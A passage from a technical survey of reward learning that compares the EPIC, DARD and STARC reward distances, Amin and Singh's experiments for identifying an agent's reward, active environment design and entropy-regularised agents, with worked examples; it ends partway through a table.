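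Optimisation makes rare errors important because it favours whatever the learned reward overrates. In *best-of-N* selection, for example, a system draws N answers from a reference policy and returns the one with the highest learned reward. The regret analysis in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) assumes a limit on the learned reward's error under the reference policy. How much protection this limit gives depends on N. Suppose the learned reward is accurate for 999 answers in 1,000 but rates the remaining one, which is worthless, above all the others. The average error is tiny, but the system returns the worthless answer about 1 per cent of the time with N = 10 and about 63 per cent with N = 1,000.

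### DARD and impossible transitions

EPIC has the opposite difficulty. It draws S and S' independently, so it evaluates the learned reward on transitions between arbitrary states, including ones that can never happen. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. No training data contain such an event, so the learned reward for it is arbitrary and distorts the distance.

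Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws the next states from a model of the environment:

C_DARD(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')],

where S' follows s and S'' follows s' in that model. The last term still pairs S' with an S'' that may not be able to follow it, but such pairs are much closer to real transitions than EPIC's are.

Wulfe and colleagues compared two measures of reward distance, DARD and EPIC, in a simulation where an agent steers between bouncing balls. One reward was equivalent to the true one for all possible transitions and was noise for impossible ones. DARD put it at distance 0 from the true reward, and EPIC put it at about 0.64. In a second simulation, with a robotic arm, a reward fitted directly to labelled values led to a return of 82.3, while one learned from preferences led to 32.8. EPIC, with coverage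 from random actions, put the preference-learned reward slightly closer to the true reward than the fitted one (0.165 against 0.182), while DARD correctly put it farther away (0.064 against 0.050).

Wulfe and colleagues do not prove a regret bound for DARD. They found that DARD works poorly where neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, because noise in the learned reward then dominates the comparison.

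### STARC

Skalse and colleagues looked for a distance that is small exactly when environment-relative regret is small. Their STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics are computed for one environment at a time, in three steps.

1. Apply a linear function c that removes potential shaping and S'-redistribution. Two rewards must have the same c(R) exactly when they differ only in these ways.
2. Divide c(R) by its size in some norm n, which removes the unit. If c(R) is zero, leave it at zero.
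3. Measure the distance between the two results with a norm, or with any metric that stays within constant factors of one.

The simplest choice of c starts from any fixed policy π, such as acting at random, with value V^π(s) in state s:

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V^π(s) + γV^π(S')],

where the expectation is over the states S' that can follow s and a. This is the Q-value of a minus the value of s, so it measures how much better it is to take a once than to follow π straight away. Skalse and colleagues call it Value-Adjusted Levelling, or VAL.

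The first step maps a constant reward to zero. If every state gives a reward of 5 and γ = 0.9, every state has value 50, and 5 − 50 + 45 = 0. The step does the same to any reward that makes all policies equally good in the given environment, even if the reward varies between states. When steps 2 and 3 use the same norm, every other reward is at distance 1 from these rewards.

Amin and Singh accept any output for an indifferent agent, but a STARC metric doesn't allow this exception because distances are symmetric. Attributing preferences to an indifferent agent counts as the same error as attributing indifference to an agent with preferences, although only the second mistake causes regret.

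### Soundness and completeness

Write J₁ and J₂ for the values of policies under rewards R₁ and R₂, and call max J₁ − min J₁ the *stakes*, the difference between the best and worst policies under R₁. A distance d is *sound* if there is a constant U such that, for all rewards R₁ and R₂ and all policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

In words, if π₂ is at least as good as π₁ under R₂, then switching from π₁ to π₂ lowers expected return under R₁ by at most U·d times the gap between the best and worst policies' expected returns under R₁. A distance is *complete* if there is a positive constant L such that, for all R₁ and R₂, some switch to a policy that is at least as good under R₂ lowers expected return under R₁ by at least L·d times that gap. Completeness also requires d = 0 when all policies are equally good under both rewards.

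Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is both sound and complete. Soundness follows from the argument behind the basic guarantee. If the norm n in step 2 is the stakes and step 3 uses the sup norm, both standardised rewards have stakes of 1, and any policy's values under them differ by at most d/(1 − γ). Switching to a policy that is no worse under R₂ therefore lowers the value under R₁ by at most 2d/(1 − γ) of the stakes, so U = 2/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 and a distance of 0.01, the agent loses at most 20 per cent of the stakes.

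The proof of completeness is geometric. Each policy makes each transition with a certain discounted frequency, and its value is the sum of each frequency times that transition's reward. The achievable frequencies form a polytope, and each reward defines a direction in which value rises. If the directions for R₁ and R₂ differ, we can move through the polytope so that value under R₁ falls while value under R₂ stays the same. Value under R₁ falls faster when the angle between the directions is larger.

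Any two sound and complete distances are therefore within constant factors of each other. Skalse and colleagues conclude that their distance, STARC, is essentially the complete answer to how to measure the difference between rewards. Skalse and Abate later use STARC to measure how far a wrong model of the agent can mislead an observer.

This conclusion depends on counting every switch that is an improvement under R₂, including switches between poor policies. Suppose the commuter's rewards for the train, the bus and walking are either (2, 1, 0) or (2, 0, 1). VAL subtracts the mean, which gives (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 0). With the Euclidean norm, the STARC distance is 1, half its maximum. A robot that fully optimised either reward would take the train and lose nothing. The distance is large because switching from the bus to walking is an improvement under the second reward but, under the first,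 loses half the difference between the best and worst options. For someone who is sure of reaching an optimal policy, a small STARC distance is a stronger requirement than necessary.

### Why EPIC is not sound

Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is unsound in every environment, despite its regret guarantee. In the earlier example environment, action a leads from every state to state 1 or 4 with equal probability, and action b leads to state 2 or 3 with equal probability.

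| | Reward in states 1 to 4 | Expected reward of a | Expected reward of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (0, 0.495, 0.495, 1) | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| Learned | (0, 0.505, 0.505, 1) | 0.5 | 0.505 |

The agent should always choose a, but the learned reward makes it always choose b, so its environment-relative regret is 1, the maximum. The EPIC distance is only about 0.007, because both rewards have the same large gap between states 1 and 4. That gap averages out whenever the agent takes action a, so it doesn't affect any decision. If we move the rewards for states 2 and 3 closer to 0.5 from either side, the EPIC distance shrinks towards zero while the regret stays at 1.

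EPIC's guarantee still holds here because it limits the loss in proportion to ‖R‖₂, the size of the whole reward. The loss is only 0.005 per step, which is small compared with rewards that run from 0 to 1. Amin and Singh's ε is 0.01 in this example, which is similarly reassuring. Soundness instead compares the loss with the stakes, which can be tiny even when the reward is large.

VAL removes the gap. With a random policy as π, it assigns 0.0025 to action a and −0.0025 to action b under the true reward, and the reverse under the learned one. Dividing by the largest entry turns these into (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which are as far apart as two rewards scaled this way can be.

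Skalse and colleagues leave open whether DARD limits regret, but the gambles show that it is not sound either. For rewards that depend only on the arrival state, DARD subtracts the average reward of the possible next states. If actions are equally likely, that average is the same from every state in the gambles, so DARD gives the same small distance as EPIC.

EPIC is not complete either. Suppose one reward gives 1 when the agent takes a particular action in state 1 and stays there, 0.1 when it takes that action and moves to state 2, and 0 otherwise. A second reward swaps the values 1 and 0.1. Under both rewards, only how often the agent takes that action in state 1 matters, so they rank all policies the same way in every environment. Yet the EPIC distance between them is positive.

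### How well the distances predict losses

Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards from 192 random environments, each with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. For each pair, they computed the environment-relative regret of optimising one reward when the other was true, then averaged over both directions. The table gives the correlation between each distance and this regret. "VAL without redistribution" removes potential shaping as VAL does, but not S'-redistribution.

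| Standard form | Euclidean norm throughout | Best combination of norms tested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 |
| VAL without redistribution | 0.782 | 0.876 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 |

VAL is clearly ahead with the Euclidean norm, but a good choice of norms nearly closes the gap. The highest score belongs to a distance that is not a STARC metric. Its norm weights each transition by its probability, which plausibly helps remove S'-redistribution. A poor choice of norm lowers the correlation even among STARC metrics, where correlations range from 0.707 to 0.873, although in theory these metrics are all equivalent up to constants. With the Euclidean norm, skipping the division in step 2 lowers VAL's correlation to 0.146.

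The test also suits STARC because it measures regret relative to the stakes in a known environment. EPIC is meant to compare rewards when the next environment is unknown, which the test did not examine.

STARC distances are hard to compute in large environments. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) object that VAL needs a policy's value function, which can take about as much computation as learning a policy, and direct comparison was meant to avoid that step. They also point out that EPIC and DARD need data on most transitions. A 10 × 10 grid, for example, has at least 10,000 transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Their own distance, SRRD, adds averages to EPIC's standard form to cope with missing transitions.

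Skalse and colleagues estimated VAL from samples in a simulated robotic arm. The estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped version of it, whose actual distance is 0, and 1.71 for its negative. The estimates put the tested rewards in the right order, but a user could not have put these numbers into a regret bound.

### One environment or all of them

A STARC distance of zero guarantees good behaviour only in the environment used to compute it. The learned reward of 530 and −520 for an even gamble has a STARC distance of zero from the true reward, yet it makes an agent refuse the gamble once the odds improve. Skalse and colleagues reply that one can use the transition probabilities of the environment where the robot will work. This works well for a factory arm but poorly for a household robot, because its owner may change those probabilities by rearranging the furniture.

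Amin and Singh's ε does not require such a forecast, but an observer who insists on a small ε may run many experiments on states whose rewards will never affect a decision. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* notes that no distance can give a lower limit on regret in every environment. For example, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies are equally good and even the worst reward is harmless.

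As a compromise, an observer who can list the environments the robot might face can compute a STARC distance in each and judge the learned reward by the largest. If step 2 uses the stakes as its norm, step 3 uses the sup norm, and the largest distance is d, then the robot loses at most 2d/(1 − γ) of the stakes in any environment on the list, though it could still lose all of them in an environment that is not on the list.

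## Can any algorithm meet these criteria?

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can build any environment can ε-identify every non-constant reward, for any ε above zero. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε. Their algorithm runs two simple searches. The first finds a best state and a worst state, and the second measures every other state against gambles between those two.

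### Finding the best and worst states

The algorithm needs only two actions. If the agent has more, the experimenter makes the extra ones behave like one of these two. To compare states s and s', the experimenter makes one action keep the agent in its current state and the other move it to the other state. If the agent stays in s, then R(s) ≥ R(s'), and if it leaves, then R(s') ≥ R(s), whatever the discount factor.

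One environment can hold d/2 such pairs, and the experimenter sees the agent's policy in all of them at once. The preferred state of each pair goes on to the next experiment, as in a knockout tournament. After about log₂ d experiments, the remaining state is at least as good as all the others. A second tournament finds a worst state.

Amin and Singh describe two separate tournaments, but the tournaments can share experiments because the winners and losers of the first round are different states. If the reward is (1, 2, 3, 4), the first experiment pairs state 1 with 2 and state 3 with 4. The second pairs state 2 with 4 (the winners) and state 1 with 3 (the losers). These two experiments are enough to show that state 4 is best and state 1 is worst.

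### Measuring the other states

In the second stage, the agent can never leave the best and worst states. In every other state, it can either stay forever or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. On the canonical scale, the gamble is worth 1 − α per step and staying is worth can(R)(s), so the agent's choice shows which is larger. The experimenter then changes α and repeats the test, halving the interval of possible values for can(R)(s) each time.

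State 2 is worth 1/3 on the canonical scale. The search for its value goes like this:

| α | Value of the gamble | Choice in state 2 | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | gamble | 0 to 0.5 |
| 3/4 | 0.25 | stay | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 5/8 | 0.375 | gamble | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 11/16 | 0.3125 | stay | 0.3125 to 0.375 |

The midpoint, about 0.344, is within 0.032 of every value in the interval. Each state has its own α, so the same four experiments also place state 3 between 0.625 and 0.6875. So six experiments in total are enough for an ε of 0.032.

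In general, k rounds of gambles leave an interval of length 2⁻ᵏ for every state, so the midpoint is off by at most half that length. The gambles therefore take about log₂(1/(2ε)) experiments, regardless of the number of states. With the tournaments included, the total is of order log d + log(1/ε), which matches the O(log(d/ε)) in Amin and Singh's theorem. For 100 states and ε = 0.01, the shared tournaments take seven experiments and the gambles take six.

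These numbers are small only because the observer sees the whole policy. An observer who sees only trajectories learns the agent's choice in one comparison or one gamble from each, since the agent either stays put or ends up in a state it can't leave. For 100 states, this observer would need 148 trajectories for the tournaments and 588 for the gambles, across the same thirteen environments.

The search also cannot correct a mistaken choice. If the agent wrongly stays in state 2 at α = 1/2, the experimenter discards every value below 0.5, and later answers lead the search towards 0.5 instead of 1/3.

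### How close this is to the minimum

Counting the possible results shows that no other algorithm using two actions can do much better as ε shrinks. Suppose we already know which states are best and worst. The canonical rewards of the other d − 2 states can be anything between 0 and 1, so they fill a cube of volume 1. A single answer is within ε of at most a smaller cube, with sides of length 2ε. An algorithm therefore needs at least (1/(2ε))^(d−2) different answers. An experiment with two actions has 2^d possible results, and n experiments have at most 2^(dn), so

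n ≥ ((d − 2)/d) · log₂(1/(2ε)).

For 100 states and ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 5.5, so every algorithm needs at least six experiments, which is the number the gambles use. More actions would lower this minimum, but it would still grow with log(1/ε). This bound does not show that the tournament's seven experiments are necessary.

### An indifferent agent

Suppose an agent has a constant reward and always stays where it is. When the agent stays instead of gambling, the algorithm takes this as evidence that the state is worth more than the gamble. After four rounds, it puts the values of states 2 and 3 between 15/16 and 1. It returns about (0, 0.97, 0.97, 1), or the same values in another order, depending on how it breaks ties in the tournament. For an indifferent agent that always gambled, it would return about (0, 0.03, 0.03, 1).

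Exact and approximate identification both accept these answers. In the first case, though, the algorithm had better information. If an agent stays in both states of a pair, the two are equally good. The two tournament experiments link all four states in this way, which proves that the reward is constant. The algorithm discards that proof because it keeps only one winner and one loser from each pair.

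### A limited stock of environments

Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic to assume that an experimenter can set every transition. Someone who builds mazes for a mouse can move the walls, but can't make a step to the left take the mouse to the far corner with probability 11/16. So they also study an experimenter who must choose from a fixed set of environments.

Such an experimenter can't always reach a given ε. No one can learn more than the feasible set left after trying every environment in the stock, and that set may contain rewards that are far from equivalent, such as (0, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 0) when the agent always visits states 1 and 4 equally often. The experimenter must still choose which environments to try first and which reward to return from the remaining feasible set.

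To choose a reward, Amin and Singh adapt the large-margin rule from Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In each state, the margin is the gap in Q-value between the agent's action and the best alternative. The rule picks the feasible reward that maximises the sum of these margins minus a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. The penalty favours rewards that are zero in most states.

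In the row of four states where the agent always moves right, let rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9. The three margins add up to

2.71R(4) − 0.81R(3) − 0.9R(2) − R(1).

The rule therefore returns (0, 0, 0, 1) when λ is below 2.71 and (0, 0, 0, 0) when λ is above 2.71. If the true reward is (1, 2, 3, 4), the first answer has an error of 2/3 on the canonical scale and the second has an error of 1.

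With several environments, Amin and Singh take the smallest margin in each state across all environments and add these minimums together. They found that adding every environment's margins separately makes the optimisation problem grow too quickly. Suppose the agent has also turned down the even gamble in state 3 between states 1 and 4. The combined rule, with a small penalty, now returns (0, 0, 6/11, 1), and the error falls to 1/3. But the largest usable penalty also falls, from 2.71 to about 0.29. In the second environment the agent has no real choice in states 1, 2 and 4, so the smallest margin in each of those states is zero and only the margin in state 3 can outweigh the penalty. A value of λ that works after one experiment can therefore produce the zero reward after two.

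### Choosing the next environment

Amin and Singh choose the next environment using the volume of the feasible set, which is the share of all bounded rewards that still fit the agent's observed behavior. For each candidate environment, they calculate how much volume each policy the agent might follow there would rule out. They then greedily choose the environment whose least informative policy rules out the most volume.

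In the row of four states, 21 per cent of rewards fit "always move right". Offering the agent the even gamble in state 3 leaves about 6 per cent if it stays and 15 per cent if it gambles, so the offer is certain to rule out only about 6 percentage points. A gamble that reaches state 4 about one time in nine splits the feasible set almost equally and is certain to rule out between 10 and 11 points, so the greedy rule chooses it over the even gamble.

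The rule looks only one step ahead, but Amin and Singh prove that this costs little. Let F be the largest volume that any strategy can guarantee to rule out in n experiments. The greedy rule then rules out at least F − v after

n · ln(F/v)

experiments, for any small volume v. The proof relies on diminishing returns: an experiment never rules out more volume late in a series than it would have ruled out earlier. Whatever the agent does, some n environments would together close the whole gap between the volume ruled out so far and F. At least one of them must close 1/n of that gap by itself, even if the agent gives its least informative response. Each greedy step therefore shrinks the gap by a factor of at least 1 − 1/n, and repeated shrinking gives the logarithm. If the best strategy needs ten experiments, the greedy rule gets within 1 per cent of F after about 46.

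### Small volume and small error

Volume is a poor guide to ε when there are many states. In a maze of 100 squares, a cube that fills 1 per cent of the space of rewards has sides 95.5 per cent as long as the full range. Ruling out 99 per cent of rewards can therefore leave the reward of every square almost as uncertain as before. To bring each side down to a tenth of the range, the experimenter has to cut the volume to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the original. With v that small, the guarantee requires about 230n experiments, compared with 4.6n when v is 1 per cent.

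Even a very small volume does not ensure a small error. Suppose the experiments fix 99 of the rewards to within a hundredth of the range and leave the last one unconstrained. The volume is then 10⁻¹⁹⁸, far smaller than that of the cube with sides of a tenth, but the guess for the last square can still be wrong by half the range. The greedy theorem guarantees efficient use of the stock of environments as measured by volume, but it does not guarantee any particular ε.

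Amin and Singh's theorem also allows measures other than volume. If the experimenter has a finite list of plausible rewards, the greedy rule can use the number of rewards remaining as its measure. When only one remains, and the true reward was on the list, the experimenter has identified it exactly.

### The maze test

Amin and Singh tested the greedy rule on their 10 by 10 mazes, with one square worth 10 and five worth 1. The agent's discount factor was 0.8, and the experimenter saw its whole policy in each maze. They couldn't feasibly compute the greedy choice exactly, so their program drew ten random mazes per round and used 1,000 sampled rewards to estimate how much volume each maze would rule out. The guarantee therefore doesn't strictly apply to the rule they tested.

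Amin and Singh compared it with two rules that choose mazes at random. One included each wall with probability 1/2, and the other varied the density of walls between rows and columns. All three used the large-margin rule with λ = 0.5 to select a reward. They also searched 100 random mazes and a range of penalties for the best result from a single maze.

| Method | Mazes | Average largest error, raw rewards |
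|---|---|---|
| best single maze | 1 | above 5 |
| better of the two random rules | 25 | 0.97 |
| greedy rule | 16 | 0.97 |
| greedy rule | 25 | 0.27 |

The averages are over 20 simulations, and the errors are in the original units of reward, not on the canonical scale.

The spread of the results is more informative than the average. A program that gave zero to any of the five smaller rewards would have an error of at least 1. The standard error of the greedy results was 0.03, which is too small for even one of the 20 runs to have had such an error, so the greedy rule led to a positive estimate for every rewarding square in every simulation. The standard error for the random rules was 0.24, so their results varied much more from run to run.

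Restricting the experimenter to walls still reduced precision. With 25 unrestricted experiments on 100 states, the gamble algorithm would have 18 rounds left after the tournament, enough to bring ε down to about two millionths.

The results did not depend much on the penalty λ, except that zero rewards appear once λ nears 1. Much smaller values gave results similar to those at 0.5, so the greedy rule's advantage does not come from a lucky choice of λ.

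### When someone else chooses the tasks

The halving search of Amin and colleagues needs only O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations when a person pursues the sum of a private reward and a task reward that the learner chooses. This bound doesn't depend on the number of states because the learner doesn't have to find the best and worst states first.

They also study a learner that cannot choose its tasks. In each round, an opponent they call nature picks any environment and any task reward, and the learner proposes a policy. If that policy earns over ε less per step than the person's own, the person counts a mistake and demonstrates the right behaviour. Otherwise the learner gets no demonstration.

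The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains every private reward still possible, and it acts as if the reward at the centre were correct. It makes a mistake when the demonstrated policy beats its own by more than ε under the true reward. Under the central reward, the demonstrated policy does not beat the learner's at all. The task reward is the same in both comparisons, so subtracting one from the other cancels it and shows which side of a plane through the centre contains the true private reward. The learner discards the other half of the ellipsoid and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the half it keeps.

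Each cut reduces the volume by a factor of at least e^(−1/(2(d+1))), where d is now the number of states other than the reference state. The cuts never remove rewards that differ from the true one by less than ε/2 in every state, so the volume can't fall below a certain size. Together these facts limit the learner to

2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d/ε)

mistakes, or O(d² log(d/ε)), no matter how many tasks nature sets. With four states and ε = 0.1 that is 101 mistakes, and with 100 states it is about 118,500.

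Amin and colleagues also prove that nature can force at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. Nature tests one state at a time and sets the task reward so that staying and leaving are equally likely to be right. The learner is wrong about half the time, and each answer halves the uncertainty about only that state. A learner that chooses its own tasks can halve the uncertainty about all states at once, so it needs far fewer demonstrations. For 100 states and ε = 0.1, the proof gives a minimum of about 50 mistakes.

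Most of the gap between 50 and 118,500 comes from using ellipsoids, because the ellipsoid drawn around the remaining half includes much of what the learner has just ruled out. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) instead cuts through the centre of gravity of the set itself. Grünbaum's theorem guarantees that any such cut removes at least 1/e of the volume, about 37 per cent, in any number of dimensions. Using this result in Amin and colleagues' argument lowers the limit for 100 states to about 800 mistakes, and makes the limit grow with d and ε at the same rate as the minimum that nature can force. However, the centre of gravity of a many-sided solid is much harder to compute than the centre of an ellipsoid.

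Complete policies are again hard for a person to provide, so Amin and colleagues give a version for single trajectories. The person watches the learner and objects to any clearly inferior action, then demonstrates from the state where the learner went wrong, because a demonstration that started over might never reach that state. One trajectory can be unrepresentative, so the learner waits for a batch of mistakes before it makes a cut. This multiplies the number of mistakes by a factor of order 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

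### Few mistakes without identification

A limit on mistakes does not show that the learner has found the reward. Nature might set the row of four states every day, with no task reward. The learner would soon move right every time and make no more mistakes, but its estimate could still be (0, 0, 0, 1) when the person's reward is (1, 2, 3, 4). The learner would fail as soon as nature offered a gamble in state 3, but nature may never offer one.

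Amin and colleagues prove that if the learner reaches a point where no possible task could make it err again, its estimate is within ε of the true reward in every state. If the estimate were off by more than ε in some state, there would be a possible task whose reward exactly cancels the estimate there. The learner would then be indifferent between that state and the reference state, and could choose the wrong one. But a learner that can't choose its tasks can't ensure that it reaches this point or tell whether it has.

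In an intermediate setting, the environment is fixed and the learner chooses only the task rewards. Identification is possible if the available policies differ enough in how often they visit each state, but it becomes less accurate as the policies become more alike.

Later work on a closely related problem shows how well an algorithm can behave without identifying the reward. A trainee doctor recommends a treatment for each patient and then sees which one an experienced colleague chooses. The colleague weighs d attributes of each treatment in a fixed way that the trainee never sees. The trainee aims to keep their total loss small, measured by the colleague's weights. Gollapudi and colleagues achieve a total loss of order d log T over T patients. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same order with a method whose computation per patient doesn't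 grow with T. It also allows for a colleague who sometimes chooses badly, which adds a term that grows with the square root of the colleague's own total loss.

*Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient method that removes the dependence on T. If the weights and the treatments are vectors of length at most 1, the total loss stays below 13√d, and no method can improve on the order √d. But the same theorem guarantees only that the final estimate of the weights lies within about 1.46 of the true weights, whereas estimating zero for every weight would always come within 1. The trainee can therefore recommend almost perfectly without any guarantee of knowing what the colleague values, because the patients may never have required a choice that would reveal it.

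### Designing environments for an uncertain learner

More recent methods for choosing environments replace volume with measures closer to what the learner needs. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a probability distribution over rewards and update it after each demonstration. For every available environment, they find the policy with the smallest expected loss under this distribution. They then ask for a demonstration in the environment where this minimum loss is largest. Unlike volume, this measure ignores uncertainty about states that never affect a decision. If the largest minimum loss is zero, the average of the remaining rewards leads to optimal behaviour in every environment of the stock.

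In the maze test, an expert walks to the nearest of three goals while avoiding squares of lava. The method located all three goals and the strips of lava after two trajectories in each of three chosen mazes. Repeating one maze revealed only the nearest goal, and three random mazes did not reveal all the goals.

The advantage over random choice was less consistent in simulated control tasks. Each learner received 50 demonstrations, and the table shows its performance in new environments. A score of 100 matches the expert and 0 matches a random policy.

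| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment | Copying the expert's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with continuous movement | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Deliberately choosing the environments clearly helped in the maze and in Swimmer. In Hopper and HalfCheetah, random choice did at least as well, within the margin of error. Learning from several environments beat learning from one in nearly every comparison, so much of the benefit comes from variety alone. In Swimmer, copying the expert did best because the same movements worked in every version of the task.

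Nitschke, in *AMBER*, generates new environments by an information-theoretic rule instead of choosing them by expected loss. Neither method has a proven limit on how many demonstrations it needs to learn a transferable reward. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove such a limit for a finite set of environments and an expert whose choices are partly random. Their method first cycles through all the environments until its estimate is reliable. It then picks the environment that would be most informative about the parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain.

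After this warm-up, the largest loss over the stock shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent features of the reward the stock can reveal, and the number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. For an environment outside the stock, the limit has a second term that more data cannot reduce. This term measures how much behaviour there depends on features of the reward that the stock cannot reveal. As with Amin and Singh's restricted experimenter, a better strategy makes faster use of the stock but cannot remove the remaining ambiguity, which requires a better stock.

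Villin and colleagues also found that active choice helped more when the environments differed from each other to varying degrees than when they were all about equally different. With 100 demonstrations from ten environments that differed to varying degrees, active choice without a warm-up had a largest loss of 0.126 in unseen environments, compared with 0.165 for the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues and 0.196 for taking the environments in turn. When the ten environments were about equally different, all three losses were between 0.029 and 0.033. With 100 random mazes to choose from, active choice did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. In both tests, active choice did at least as well without the warm-up that its proof requires.

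It often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. These mazes are informative because the expert chooses with equal probability among equally good actions, so its aimless movement is evidence that all the squares within reach have the same reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues had earlier written that such mazes provide no information, which is true if the expert is an optimal agent that breaks ties in an unknown way.

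## What changes when the agent's choices are noisy?

Amin and Singh's agent always takes a best action, so its choices show which of two options is better but not by how much. Many agents sometimes take the worse option, and an observer can estimate how much better the other option is from how often this happens.

The usual model is the *entropy-regularised agent*. It maximises the expected discounted sum of f(s, a) + λH(π(·|s)), where f(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. The entropy H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s) measures how random the agent's choice is, and λ > 0 sets how much the agent values that randomness. Cao and colleagues derive its only optimal policy, known as the softmax:

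π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/λ).

Here Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γE[V(s')], and V(s) = λ log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/λ) is the value of state s, including future entropy bonuses. The denominator equals exp(V(s)/λ), so the policy is π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ). Every action has positive probability. As λ approaches 0, the agent approaches an ordinary optimal one.

The commuter from earlier has rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for the train, the bus and walking. With noisy choices and λ = 1, the commuter takes the train on 67 per cent of days, takes the bus on 24 per cent and walks on 9 per cent. If the rewards are 2, 0 and 1 instead, the percentages for the bus and walking are swapped. An observer of ordinary days can therefore predict what the commuter will do in a train strike, which was impossible when the commuter always took the train.

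### One free value per state

Taking logarithms of the policy and rearranging gives

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')].

Suppose the observer knows the policy, the transition probabilities, γ and λ. The only unknown on the right is V. Cao and colleagues prove that V could be anything: for every function v of the state, exactly one reward produces the policy π and has v as its value function, namely

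f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')].

Adding γE[v(s')] to both sides shows that the Q-value of a would be λ log π(a|s) + v(s) if v were the value function. Putting this into the formula for V gives v(s) + λ log Σ_a π(a|s), which is v(s) because the probabilities sum to 1. So v solves the agent's version of Bellman's equation. That equation has only one solution, so v is the value function, and the softmax then returns π.

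With d states and k actions, the reward has dk entries. The policy has only d(k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. This leaves d free values in the reward, one per state.

Any two rewards that fit the policy therefore differ by potential shaping and nothing else. This is much less ambiguity than an optimal agent leaves, since its rewards for inferior actions could be anything low enough. (If rewards may also depend on the next state, the policy still depends only on their averages, so S'-redistribution remains invisible.)

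Setting v = 0 gives the simplest compatible reward, λ log π(a|s). Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods effectively make a similar choice, which amounts to assuming that the agent ignores the future.

### Scale and indifference become visible

If the reward depends only on the state where the agent arrives, as in Amin and Singh's model, one environment can be enough. For the row of four states, where the agent can stay or move right, the table shows how often it stays when γ = 0.9 and λ = 1.

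| Reward | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3, 4) | 4% | 8% | 19% | 50% |
| (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) | 22% | 28% | 37% | 50% |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 25% | 22% | 19% | 50% |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An optimal agent could always move right under all four rewards, but the noisy agent behaves differently under each, so the observer can work backwards from the percentages. Let U(s) = R(s) + γV(s) be the value of arriving in s. The log-odds of moving rather than staying in state 3 equal U(4) − U(3). For the reward in the top row, the log-odds in states 1, 2 and 3 are 3.20, 2.40 and 1.43, which determine U up to an additive constant. The softmax formula then gives V, and R = U − γV equals (1, 2, 3, 4) minus a constant.

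Cao and colleagues give the exact condition for identifying rewards that depend on the current state, and the same condition works for arrival rewards. Any function of the state whose expected next value never depends on the action must be constant. In a deterministic environment, we can call two states linked if the agent can move to either one from some state, possibly one of the two. The condition then holds exactly when a chain of links connects every pair of states. The condition fails in the earlier environment with two even gambles, one between states 1 and 4 and the other between states 2 and 3, so the rewards (0, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 0) still produce the same behavior.

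These results justify a stricter definition of success. When λ is known, an algorithm should recover the reward up to an added constant, so returning (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for (1, 2, 3, 4) is a mistake because the scale is wrong. The entropy bonus fixes the scale, much as a known task reward did for Amin, Jiang and Singh. If λ is unknown, the algorithm again cannot determine the scale, because doubling both λ and the reward leaves every probability unchanged.

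The exception for constant rewards is no longer needed, because an indifferent agent like Ben now has to choose all actions equally often. But if the reward may depend on the action, equal frequencies in one environment don't prove that the reward is constant. For example, an agent with γ = 0.9 can stay in one of two places or move to the other. If its only rewards are those from the earlier example of shaping (9 for moving to place 2, −1 for staying there and −10 for moving back), it still chooses each action half the time.

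Weak preferences also take longer to measure. Let the Q-values of two actions differ by δ, and let p be the probability that the agent takes the better one. The usual large-sample formula for log-odds implies that an observer needs about

λ² / (r²δ²p(1 − p))

choices to estimate δ with a standard error of r times δ.

| Gap δ | How often the agent takes the better action | Choices needed for a 10% error |
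|---|---|---|
| 0.1λ | 52.5% | 40,000 |
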